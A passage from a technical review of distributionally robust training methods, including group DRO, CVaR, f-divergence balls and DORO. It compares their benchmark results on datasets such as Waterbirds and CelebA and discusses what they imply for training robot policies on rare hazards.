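Fitting both examples requires 2*a* + *b* = 1 and *a* + 2*b* = 0. The only solution is *a* = 2/3 and *b* = −1/3, which gives θ = (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). The example weights do not appear in these equations, so they affect how quickly each example is fitted but not where training ends. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits (five 0s and one 1). ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

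The result also holds for very wide neural networks, and a weak regularisation penalty does not change it. If a penalised model still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary ERM by at most O(√ε). Reweighting can therefore help only if regularisation noticeably worsens the fit to the training data, which agrees with the experiments on CelebA.

The theory assumes training that continues indefinitely, networks much wider than those in common use, and weights that settle at positive values. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can let group DRO beat ERM on some easier tasks. In robotics, the theory's relevance depends on whether a policy fits its demonstrations almost perfectly. The regression result covers problems like behaviour cloning with squared error, and a large network can memorise a small set of demonstrations. If the dataset is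 large and training makes only a few passes over it, some loss will remain and the weights can still affect the learned policy.

Zhai and colleagues suggest using more data or a better starting point. Pretraining on a large dataset provides a better starting point but does not remove the problem. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 73.9% on Waterbirds after ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions.

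### A correction for small groups

Even with a strong penalty, the generalisation gap varies between groups. In the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but 1.0 point lower for the largest. Equal training losses would therefore leave the smallest group with a higher loss on new images.

Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

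$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \left[\hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right]$$

The square root reflects standard results in learning theory, in which the possible gap shrinks as the number of examples grows. The user chooses the constant *C* by trying several values on the validation set. On Waterbirds, the best was 2:

| Group | Training images | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds over land | 3,498 | 0.03 |
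| Waterbirds over water | 1,057 | 0.06 |
| Landbirds over water | 184 | 0.15 |
| Waterbirds over land | 56 | 0.27 |

Waterbirds over land now count as the worst group until their training loss is about 0.23 lower than the loss for landbirds over land. The correction raised worst-group accuracy on new images from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. With *C* at 4, the correction was too strong, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

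In group DRO, this term affects which group counts as the worst. It would have no effect in ERM, because adding a constant to the average loss does not change which model minimises it.

The correction depends only on the number of examples, so 50 frames of one flooded street would get the same correction as 50 frames of 50 different streets. It also gives a rare group more influence without adding information about it. Jo and colleagues' method, whose margins also shrink with √*n*<sub>g</sub>, at least trains on altered versions of the examples.

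### Fixed weights

A simpler alternative is to upweight rare groups by a fixed amount, usually by sampling every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with ERM and group DRO, using the best settings they found for each. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
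| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Compared with ERM at its best settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28, 41 and 11 points and lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. Upweighting achieved most of that gain on the image datasets but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI. Equal weights do not produce equal losses, because some groups are harder than others. On MultiNLI, upweighting appeared to put too much emphasis on the rarest group while others did worse.

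Sagawa and colleagues prove that, if the loss is convex, the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss for some set of fixed weights. Fixed weights could therefore match group DRO in principle, but finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first.

Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and a single parameter. One value of the parameter has a loss of 0.6 on both points, while two other values each do well on one point but have a loss of 1.0 on the other. Suppose the loss on the better point is 0. With equal weights, the first value has an average loss of 0.6 and the other two have 0.5, so weighted training picks one of those two. Unequal weights lower the weighted average loss of one of them even further. No fixed weighting therefore selects the first value, although its worst loss is 0.6 instead of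 1.0.

The group DRO objective selects the compromise, but the algorithm is not guaranteed to find it in a non-convex problem. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation*, also study when DRO amounts to averaging the loss over a suitably weighted dataset. They conclude that neither DRO nor curating the training data fully solves bias against particular groups.

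### Balancing the data instead

Idrissi and colleagues tested an even simpler method, which discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. For Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose among them using group labels in the validation set.

| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
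|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Sampling groups equally | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding examples | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest average, but only because of its result on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averages 81.3%, compared with 82.2% for discarding examples, and the difference on each dataset is within the variation between runs. Discarding examples was also about seven times faster per pass and depended less on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, the average for discarding examples fell by 1.5 points, while group DRO's fell by 10.3.

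ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 85.5% in this table, far higher than the 6.7% to 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues found, depending on the settings. Group DRO's accuracy varies less, from 76.9% to 91.4% across the two papers. The size of group DRO's reported advantage therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned ERM.

Discarding examples can work better than sampling rare ones more often, because a network that sees the same 56 images repeatedly can memorise them while still using the background to classify the thousands of others. Once the majority groups are cut to 56 images each, the background no longer predicts the type of bird. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result, that balancing the groups lowers the worst-group error of a type of linear classifier when the data have heavy tails.

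Training on unequal groups can work better than training on equal ones. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, trained models on 343 mixtures of four groups and found many unequal mixtures that did about as well as the balanced one. They also derived a way to calculate which groups to enlarge, based on how easily a network can distinguish the object and the background. In one test on synthetic Waterbirds images, repeating rare images until the groups were equal lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, from 37.6% to 36.6%. Repeating images to reach the calculated mixture raised it to 54.1%, and discarding images to reach such a mixture raised it to 84.8%.

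For robots, discarding data could do much more harm than these benchmarks suggest. In the earlier flood example, cutting each of the three groups to 50 frames would leave 150 frames out of 20,000. That may be enough to distinguish two types of bird with a pretrained network, but a driving policy also has to learn ordinary driving from the same data.

### Where group DRO does better than balancing

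MultiNLI is the clearest case in favour of group DRO. Only about 7% of its training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence. Giving its six groups equal weight raises that share to 50%, because three of the groups consist of such pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this overcorrects for a shortcut that helps with only a small part of the data, and that the harm cancels out the benefit. Group DRO can instead give little weight to an easy group, even a rare one, and more to a large group that is hard.

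This result has held up in later work. Jeong, Kahng and Kim compared methods on eight datasets in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025). On MultiNLI, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 76.0%, the highest of the 21 methods in their table, compared with 72.3% for resampling and 68.8% for reweighting. Across all eight datasets, however, reweighting averaged 68.7%, group DRO 67.4% and ERM 57.6%.

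Robot data probably resemble MultiNLI more than Waterbirds. Most hazards are absent from most frames, and the groups differ in difficulty, so weighting the groups equally could devote much of the training to rare conditions that the policy already handles well. No experiment on these benchmarks tests this directly.

Group DRO also compares well with some methods that change only part of a network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared it with last-layer retraining, which refits only the final layer of a network trained by ERM. Most of the training sets had just 800 examples. Group DRO generally corrected more of the errors on rare groups, probably because it could change every parameter, but it sometimes lowered accuracy on the majority groups. Jeong and colleagues' results were more mixed. Last-layer retraining reached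 91.0% on Waterbirds, well above group DRO's 78.6%, but only 68.5% on MultiNLI.

The new method that Jeong and colleagues propose, MEDRO, addresses a different weakness. Group DRO trains one classifier for all groups, which may be too restrictive if the groups call for different decisions. MEDRO keeps a shared network for extracting features but adds a separate final layer, or head, for each group. If *R*<sub>ij</sub> is the loss of head *i* on data from group *j*, the objective is

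$$\min_{\theta}\ \left[\sum_i R_{ii}(\theta) + \gamma \max_{i,j} R_{ij}(\theta)\right]$$

The sum trains each head on its own group. The maximum guards against the worst mismatch between a head and a group, which matters because the group is unknown when the model is in use. With four groups, there are 16 head-group pairs. The user sets γ to balance the two terms. MEDRO makes a prediction by averaging the heads' outputs or by weighting them with a small extra network.

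MEDRO averaged 69.5% across the eight datasets, or 70.0% with the extra network. Giving group DRO several heads without the new objective raised its average only from 67.4% to 67.8%, so most of the improvement came from the objective. On MultiNLI, MEDRO scored 75.7%, no better than group DRO. The method would need care in a robot that outputs continuous actions, because if one head steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging them would steer the robot into it.

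### New conditions and missing groups

All of these results concern groups that appear in the training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested group DRO on ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in real use. Many of these tests involve conditions absent from training. In one, an animal classifier is trained on photographs from some wildlife cameras and tested on photographs from others. The table shows results for five of the ten datasets, and higher scores are better.

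| Dataset | What changes | Score | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Proportions of known demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | F1 score averaged over species | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | Average accuracy | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| FMoW | Later years, and proportions of known regions | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 30.8 |
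| PovertyMap | New countries, and urban or rural areas | Worse of the urban and rural correlations | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Group DRO improved on ERM only for CivilComments, the one dataset in which every test group also appears in training. It scored lower on the other nine datasets, although some of the differences were within the variation between runs. On Camelyon17, it concentrates on the training hospital with the highest loss, but there is no reason to expect that hospital to be the one most like the new hospital. A home robot that trains on the hardest of its recorded kitchens would have the same problem in a new kitchen.

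On the three WILDS datasets where Jeong and colleagues tested it, MEDRO did better than group DRO but only slightly better than ERM. It scored 31.5 on iWildCam, compared with 31.0 for ERM, and 87.8% on Camelyon17, compared with 84.2% for ERM with a pretrained network.

Some new conditions don't lower performance. Koh and colleagues also considered a test of object recognition across locations in BDD100K, a driving dataset, but left it out of the benchmark because the change of location caused no appreciable drop in performance.

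A more direct test removes the rare groups from training. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) did this with Waterbirds, so that every training image showed a waterbird over water or a landbird over land. Worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% for ERM and from 82.2% to 27.6% for group DRO. The background then predicts the bird in every training image, so no reweighting of those images can make a network rely on it less. A stronger starting model did not solve the problem either. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, the worst-group accuracy of the fine-tuned CLIP model fell from 73.9% to 18.7% when the background always matched the bird in training.

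## Training on the worst cases without group labels

Group DRO gives no extra weight to a hazard that nobody has labelled. Duchi and Namkoong instead give more weight to individual cases with higher losses, up to a limit. Without the limit, all the weight would go to the single case with the highest loss.

### Limiting the reweighting

Suppose a dataset has *n* cases, and a new distribution *Q* multiplies the weight of case *i* by a factor *r*<sub>i</sub>. A factor of 1 leaves the weight unchanged and a factor of 0 removes the case. The factors have to average 1, so that the total weight stays the same. An f-divergence measures how far *Q* is from the data by applying a convex function *f*, with *f*(1) = 0, to each factor and averaging the results. The uncertainty set contains every *Q* for which this average is at most ρ:

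$$D_f(Q\,\|\,\hat{P}_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(r_i) \;\le\; \rho$$

This set is an f-divergence ball of radius ρ. At ρ = 0 the method is the same as ERM, and at any radius it only reweights recorded cases.

Duchi and Namkoong mostly use the Cressie–Read family of functions, which has one setting, *k* > 1:

$$f_k(t) = \frac{t^k - kt + k - 1}{k(k-1)}$$

With *k* = 2 this is (*t* − 1)²/2, which gives the χ²-divergence. With a larger *k*, big increases in weight add more to the sum. Multiplying a case's weight by 10 adds about 23 at *k* = 1.5, 40.5 at *k* = 2 and 830 at *k* = 4. For the same ρ, a smaller *k* therefore gives a larger ball and protects against greater shifts.

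### Why only losses above a threshold count

Finding the worst distribution directly means solving for *n* factors. An equivalent formula, the dual, replaces them with a single number η:

$$\mathcal{R}_k(\theta) = \min_{\eta}\left\{ c_k(\rho)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(\theta) - \eta)_+^{k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*} + \eta \right\}$$

$$k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}, \qquad c_k(\rho) = \big(1 + k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}$$

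The subscript + turns negative values into zero, so a case with a loss below η adds nothing to the expectation.

The threshold exists because the factors must average 1 and cannot be negative. Raising the weight of some cases means lowering the weight of others, and the worst distribution lowers it most for the cases with the lowest losses. If ρ is large enough, cases with losses at or below the optimal η get zero weight and drop out of the objective. A case with a loss ℓ above η has a weight proportional to (ℓ − η) raised to the power *k*<sub>\*</sub> − 1, which is the excess loss itself at *k* = 2 and its square at *k* = 1.5. If ρ is small, η lies below every loss and all the cases keep some weight.

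The dual also simplifies training. It replaces the minimum over models of a maximum over distributions with a single joint minimisation over θ and η, which is convex if the loss is convex in θ. For larger datasets, Duchi and Namkoong use a fast search to compute the worst-case weights at each step, then take an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss.

### Conditional value at risk

As *k* grows without limit, the penalty on reweighting can turn into a simple cap, under which no case's weight may rise by a factor of more than 1/α. The worst distribution then spreads its weight evenly over the fraction α of cases with the highest losses. Their average loss is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and its dual has the same threshold:

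$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{\eta}\left\{ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(\theta) - \eta)_+\big] + \eta \right\}$$

If 95 of 100 losses are 0.1, four are 1 and one is 10, the mean loss is 0.235. CVaR at 5% averages the worst five, which gives (10 + 4 × 1)/5 = 2.8. The dual formula gives the same value with η = 1. Only the loss of 10 exceeds that threshold, so the result is 20 × 9/100 + 1 = 2.8. CVaR at 1% is 10, the single worst loss.

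| Objective | Weight on the 95 losses of 0.1 | Weight on the four losses of 1 | Weight on the loss of 10 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (ERM) | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.235 |
| χ² ball, ρ = 0.5 | 82% | 7% | 11% | 1.23 |
| χ² ball, ρ = 2 | 69% | 10% | 21% | 2.23 |
| χ² ball, ρ = 30 | 0% | 23% | 77% | 7.95 |
| CVaR at 5% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 |
| CVaR at 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 |

CVaR at 5% and the χ² ball with ρ = 2 give the worst case about the same weight. But CVaR gives the 95 easy cases no weight, while the χ² ball gives them over two-thirds of the total. At ρ = 30, the χ² threshold rises to about 0.29, so the easy cases get no weight there either.

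CVaR is an upper bound on the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of that group. This holds because putting all the weight on such a group multiplies the weight of its cases by at most 1/α, which the cap allows.

In the earlier flood example, the 50 flooded frames made up 0.25% of the data. If every frame's loss equals its condition's loss, CVaR at 0.25% is 5.0, the loss on the flooded frames. At 1%, the tail also includes 150 night frames, and CVaR falls to about 1.5.

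The worst fraction of cases may not correspond to any particular condition. Suppose fog makes up 1% of a car's data and every foggy frame has a loss of 3. If another 1% are clear-day frames with a loss of 4, because the demonstrator steered erratically, CVaR at 1% averages the loss over only those frames and gives fog no weight. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their approach is more conservative than methods that are given the subpopulations.

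Their analysis of mixed populations shows that a smaller α reduces the larger population's influence on the model. Suppose 90% of the data are centred on 0 and 10% on 10, with the same random spread, and a model has to predict one number for all of them. Minimising the average squared error gives 1. As α shrinks towards zero, the CVaR solution moves towards 5, the midpoint, where both populations have the same expected loss and their shares no longer matter. DRO changes the ideal solution only when no single model is best for every kind of case. When one model is best for all of them, such as a correctly specified linear model with symmetric, single-peaked noise, DRO has the same ideal solution as ordinary training.

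### How much data the tail requires

Focusing on high losses makes learning slower. Duchi and Namkoong compare the worst-case loss of the trained model with the lowest one possible. Ignoring logarithms, the difference shrinks with the number of cases *n* at the rate

$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}$$

Halving the error therefore takes 2 to the power max(*k*<sub>\*</sub>, 2) times as much data.

| *k* | *k*<sub>\*</sub> | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve it |
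|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | *n*<sup>−1/2</sup> | 4 times |
| 2 | 2 | *n*<sup>−1/2</sup> | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 3 | *n*<sup>−1/3</sup> | 8 times |
| 1.1 | 11 | *n*<sup>−1/11</sup> | 2,048 times |

At *k* = 1.1, the weight of a case grows with the tenth power of its excess loss, so the result depends on extremely high losses that may be too rare to appear in the sample. Duchi and Namkoong prove that no method can improve on these rates in general. Their proof uses the hardest problems, where the loss is zero except in very rare cases, when it is large. But when the worst-case loss changes smoothly with the parameters, the error eventually shrinks as *n*<sup>−1/2</sup> for the whole family.

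CVaR keeps the faster rate but starts from a worse position. To estimate a model's CVaR within ε, when losses lie between −*B* and *B*, the number of cases must be of the order

$$\frac{B^2}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}$$

according to Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, who also shows that no estimator can do substantially better. Halving ε still takes four times the data, but an α of 0.1% takes about 1,000 times as much as the ordinary average does. In a dataset of 10,000 cases, that α leaves about ten in the tail. At ten frames a second, all of them could come from one second of driving.

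Other divergences can require far more cases. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the limit of the Cressie–Read family as *k* approaches 1, Li finds that the required number grows exponentially in 1/ε. For total variation, no fixed number is enough for every possible distribution, because the worst-case loss can depend on an event too rare to appear in the sample. These results favour CVaR or a *k* of at least 2 for a developer with limited data.

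### Simulations and tests on real data

Duchi and Namkoong first trained linear classifiers on 100 simulated points, 10% of which had the wrong label. They then rotated the rule that generated the labels and tested the classifiers on 100,000 new points. Without rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss. Under large rotations the order reversed, and the most robust version, with *k* = 1.5, did best. The loss in this test grows with a model's confidence in a wrong answer, so part of the advantage may come from more cautious predictions.

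In another simulation, which resembled a tail failure, one of five inputs had an extra effect on the outcome when it exceeded 1.645, which happened in about 5% of cases. A linear model cannot represent a rule that changes at a threshold, so the robust solution is a compromise between the common and rare cases that adds half of the extra effect in every case. With 2,000 training points, increasing the robustness lowered the 90th-percentile loss and slightly raised the average loss. A robot that needs to brake only when it sees an obstacle would need a model that can distinguish the two cases, because braking half as hard all the time would not help in either case.

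In the clearest test on real data, Duchi and Namkoong replaced up to 10% of 60,000 handwritten training digits with typed ones, without giving the classifier labels for which were typed. They used *k* = 2 and several values of ρ. The table gives percentage error rates on new typed digits for ERM and for DRO with ρ = 50.

| Typed images in training | All digits, ERM | All digits, DRO | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, DRO |
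|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 |

DRO lowered the error on typed digits in every row, and it helped most on hard digits such as 9. The error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 points and stayed below 1%. When training included no typed digits, however, DRO lowered the overall error by only 0.6 points and raised the error on the digit 6 from 35.6% to 38.4%. Adding 60 typed images to ordinary training lowered the overall error by 5.2 points, about nine times as much as DRO achieved without any.

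In the crime test, models predicted a community's violent crime per person from 122 facts about it. Over 50 random splits of 2,118 communities into 1,800 for training and 318 for testing, DRO had a much lower maximum loss than three standard kinds of regularised regression, and a similar or slightly higher median loss. As ρ increased from 0.001 to 10, DRO's maximum loss fell and its median loss slowly rose.

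The last test was to recognise 120 dog breeds from 100 training photographs of each. Duchi and Namkoong counted a prediction as correct if the right breed was among the model's top five. On the hardest breed, accuracy was 17% with DRO and 3% with ERM. Overall accuracy was also higher with DRO, at 38% compared with 28%. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO acted partly as regularisation, which ERM could also get by other means. The gains shrank once ρ exceeded 10.

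All of these models were linear, although the digit classifier used features from a trained neural network. When a large network fits its training data almost perfectly, this method may end up close to ERM, as group DRO can.

### Choosing *k* and ρ

The theory does not give the right *k* and ρ for a given task, and Duchi and Namkoong leave that question open. They suggest two practical approaches, both using differences within the available data as a substitute for future changes.

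In one approach, developers sort the training cases by the value the model has to predict and cut them into five equal groups. They hold out 20% of each group, train on the rest with various settings, and choose the settings with the lowest loss on the worst of the five held-out sets. For a driving policy, they could sort frames by how hard the demonstrator braked. The group with the hardest braking would probably contain many of the dangerous moments, but it would miss any hazard the driver failed to respond to. In a simulation with a 10% minority, this approach lowered the loss on the minority while raising the average loss very little.

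The other approach requires a small extra dataset from conditions that are harder than average. Duchi and Namkoong tested it on simulated groups that varied continuously from common to rare. They tuned the settings on 100 cases from the middle of the range, and the model did well on the rarest group, which never appeared in the 1,000 training cases. The relationship between inputs and outcomes changed steadily across the range, so settings that suited the middle also suited the rare end. Tuning on moderate rain might similarly help a robot in heavy rain, but it would be little help on a flooded road.

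A developer who knows the share α of the smallest important group could calculate ρ instead. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, show that with the χ²-divergence, a radius of

$$\rho = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right)^2$$

makes the worst-case loss an upper bound on the loss of every group at least that large. The bound can be very loose. At α = 5% the formula gives ρ = 180.5. In the example with 100 losses, a radius of 49.5 is already enough to put all the weight on the loss of 10, so the bound is 10, while CVaR at 5% is 2.8.

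Setting α to the smallest group's true share of the data also worked poorly in practice. On the celebrity photographs, that share was about 0.8%, but CVaR worked best with an α of 10% and the χ² version with 30%. Zhai and colleagues could find these values only because their validation images had group labels. They tried several ways of choosing a model without such labels and found none satisfactory. These methods may therefore still need group labels for tuning, even though they train without them.

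### When the worst case is a bad label

A high loss can mean that the model handles a real situation badly or that the recorded answer is wrong. If the loss of 10 in the example comes from a labelling error, CVaR at 1% trains the model on that error alone. Robot demonstrations can contain similar errors, such as a mistimed recording or an operator pressing the wrong control.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, explain the sensitivity mathematically. They prove that when training with an f-divergence ball produces a model, ERM with a steeper loss function could have produced the same one. A steeper loss gives more influence to cases where the model's error is large. The result covers regression with a single numerical output, such as predicting a steering angle. They conclude that DRO can make such predictions robust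 to changes in the data, but that users must take extra care to exclude outliers.

Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of outliers on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. With 5,049 training cases, CVaR and χ² DRO were less accurate than ERM on new cases, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then removed the 200 cases with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining cases, both DRO methods trained steadily and did well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM became only slightly worse, but the DRO methods again became inaccurate and unstable.

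The flipped labels are the stronger evidence because the cause is certain in that case. Removing high-loss cases can also remove correct examples of unusual situations, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not identify outliers perfectly.

### Discarding the highest losses

Zhai and colleagues propose a remedy called DORO, which assumes that a fraction ε of the data are outliers. In each training batch, it discards the fraction ε of cases with the highest losses, then applies CVaR or the χ² version to the rest. In the example with 100 losses, an ε of 1% removes the case with a loss of 10, and CVaR at 5% falls from 2.8 for all 100 losses to 0.83 for the remaining 99.

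The researchers compared the methods on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| χ² ball | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| χ² ball with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO improved on plain DRO in every column, but its advantage over ERM was large only on CelebA. Average accuracy on CelebA was 92.9% for CVaR with DORO, 82.8% for plain CVaR and 95.0% for ERM. Training was still less steady than with ERM. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy on CelebA across passes over the data was 21 points for plain CVaR, 17 for CVaR with DORO and 9 for ERM.

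For rare hazards, DORO may discard the cases that matter. Suppose the flooded frames have the highest losses in the data, and training uses batches of 256 with ε at 1%. DORO then discards the two frames with the highest losses in each batch. Flooded frames make up 0.25% of the data, so about 97% of batches contain two or fewer of them, and the policy would learn nothing from floods in those batches.

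The theoretical guarantee has a similar limit. Let α be the smallest group's share and σ² an upper limit on the average squared loss over the clean data. Zhai and colleagues prove that the loss on the worst group is at most the larger of two quantities, three times the CVaR that remains after discarding and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

If α and ε are both 1% and σ is 1, this expression is about 30. But under the same assumptions, a group with a 1% share cannot have an average loss above 10, so the bound is uninformative. It becomes informative only when outliers are less than about a ninth as common as the group. For a hazard seen in one frame out of 10,000, that means fewer than about one bad label in 90,000.

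### Work since DORO

Two recent papers treat a high loss in opposite ways. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) also starts with an f-divergence ball, but looks for the distribution in it with the lowest loss. Training then gives less weight to high-loss cases, on the assumption that their labels are probably wrong. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) looks for the highest loss, as is usual, and so gives high-loss cases more weight. Its experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with wrong labels on 10% and then 20% of the training images. Giving extra weight to high-loss images still worked better than giving it to random ones.

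*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* proposes that wrong labels produce erratic losses during training, whereas cases from a neglected group produce consistently high losses. If so, a developer could separate the two by tracking each case's loss over time. However, the wrong labels in this test were random. An annotator who always overlooks traffic cones would make consistent errors, which this method might not separate from real hazards.

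In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) object that DORO's theory describes the best possible solution, but its training algorithm has not been proven to find one or to finish in reasonable time. They also argue that f-divergence methods are poorly suited to handling outliers because they give extreme cases extra weight.

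Their alternative treats errors in the training data and changes after deployment as separate problems. It uses a Wasserstein ball, which limits how far cases can move instead of how much their weights can change. For the models they study, guarding against the shifts this ball allows amounts to adding a penalty on large parameters to the average loss. The algorithm then estimates each parameter update using averages that a few corrupted cases cannot greatly distort. If a fraction ε of the training data is corrupt, the error in the worst-case loss is at most proportional to √ε. The proof covers linear predictors with convex losses but not the neural networks in most robot policies.

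*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends the idea behind DORO to models that predict the time until an event, such as a death or a mechanical failure. In these models the loss on one case depends on other cases, so an algorithm cannot just sort the losses and discard the highest. The paper's algorithm repeatedly adjusts two sets of weights, one to reduce the influence of outliers and the other to emphasise the worst fraction of the remaining cases. For ordinary losses, CVaR with DORO is a special case of this method. In simulations with outliers, the method trained steadily, while f-divergence DRO did not. It still needs a value for ε, and a rare hazard with a very high loss can still look like an outlier.

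### When to use labelled groups instead

Group labels are clearly better when the only record of a trial is whether it succeeded or failed. All failures then have the same loss, so reweighting within an f-divergence ball can increase their total weight but gives no basis for weighting some failures more than others. If a policy fails in 2% of trials, CVaR at 5% is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, wherever the failures occur. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, with a right-or-wrong loss, ranking models by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by average error, until the worst-case error reaches its maximum of 1.

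Suppose one policy fails in 2% of trials in every condition. Another fails in all foggy trials, which make up 1% of the total, and in about 1% of the rest. Both have an average failure rate of about 2% and a CVaR of about 0.4, but their worst-group failure rates are 2% and 100%. If the loss records only whether a trial failed, group labels are needed to tell the policies apart. CVaR can distinguish them if the loss is graded, for example by the distance to an obstacle, and it can then be applied to whole runs of a simulated robot as well as to single frames.

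Optimising the robust version of a right-or-wrong loss also takes more data for the same guarantee. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) considers tasks that some available model can perform without error. Halving the guaranteed error normally takes twice as much data. It takes four times as much with a χ² ball of fixed radius, and eight times as much with *k* = 1.5. Ordinary ERM achieves these rates up to logarithmic factors, so a special training method has no benefit.

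Group labels also help when the data contain many errors. A mislabelled case with a high loss always enters the CVaR tail, but it affects group DRO mainly if its group has a lot of weight, and the group's other cases dilute it. This protection requires enough cases in each estimate. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, used group DRO to divide a language model's training between mathematics, code and instruction following. The domain with the highest estimated loss changed 52 times in 145 steps, often because of noise. A brief jump in the code loss, to about 30 times its usual level, raised the weight on code from 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed there after the loss fell. Their remedy includes limiting how far any new measurement can depart from the recent median. Small robot domains could have the same problem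 with noise.

When developers can name the important conditions and label them reasonably well, group DRO is the better choice. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, it reached 87% to 89% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. CVaR with DORO reached 72%, but the two results came from different networks and groups, so the comparison is only rough.

CVaR is more useful when the hazards are unknown, the loss is graded, the labels are reliable and the tail contains at least a few hundred independent cases. Developers with fewer cases can still review the highest-loss ones by hand, correct bad labels and turn any real hazard they recognise into a labelled group.

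## Weighting robot datasets by their worst domain

Group DRO produces a trained model and a set of group weights. Re-Mix and ProMix, the two main attempts to apply it to robot demonstrations, discard the model and use the weights as the rates at which to sample each domain when training a separate policy.

Sampling rates matter because developers now pool very different data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of policies that turn images and instructions into actions, reports that training datasets grew from 130,000 recorded episodes for RT-1 to 970,000 for OpenVLA. But more data can make a policy worse. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), policies pretrained on a public collection succeeded in 77.3% of simulated trials. Adding data from other real robots lowered this to 73.8%, and adding simulated data as well lowered it to 72.1%.

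Developers often weight robot datasets by judgement. The public Open X-Embodiment collection combines more than 60 datasets, but its creators trained their RT-X models on 12 of them, with weights based on expert intuition.

### DoReMi and excess loss

The recipe comes from language models, which train on mixtures of web pages, books, code and other text. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, train three models in turn:

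1. A small reference model trains in the ordinary way on a default mixture.
2. A proxy model of the same size trains with group DRO, which adjusts the domain weights as it goes.
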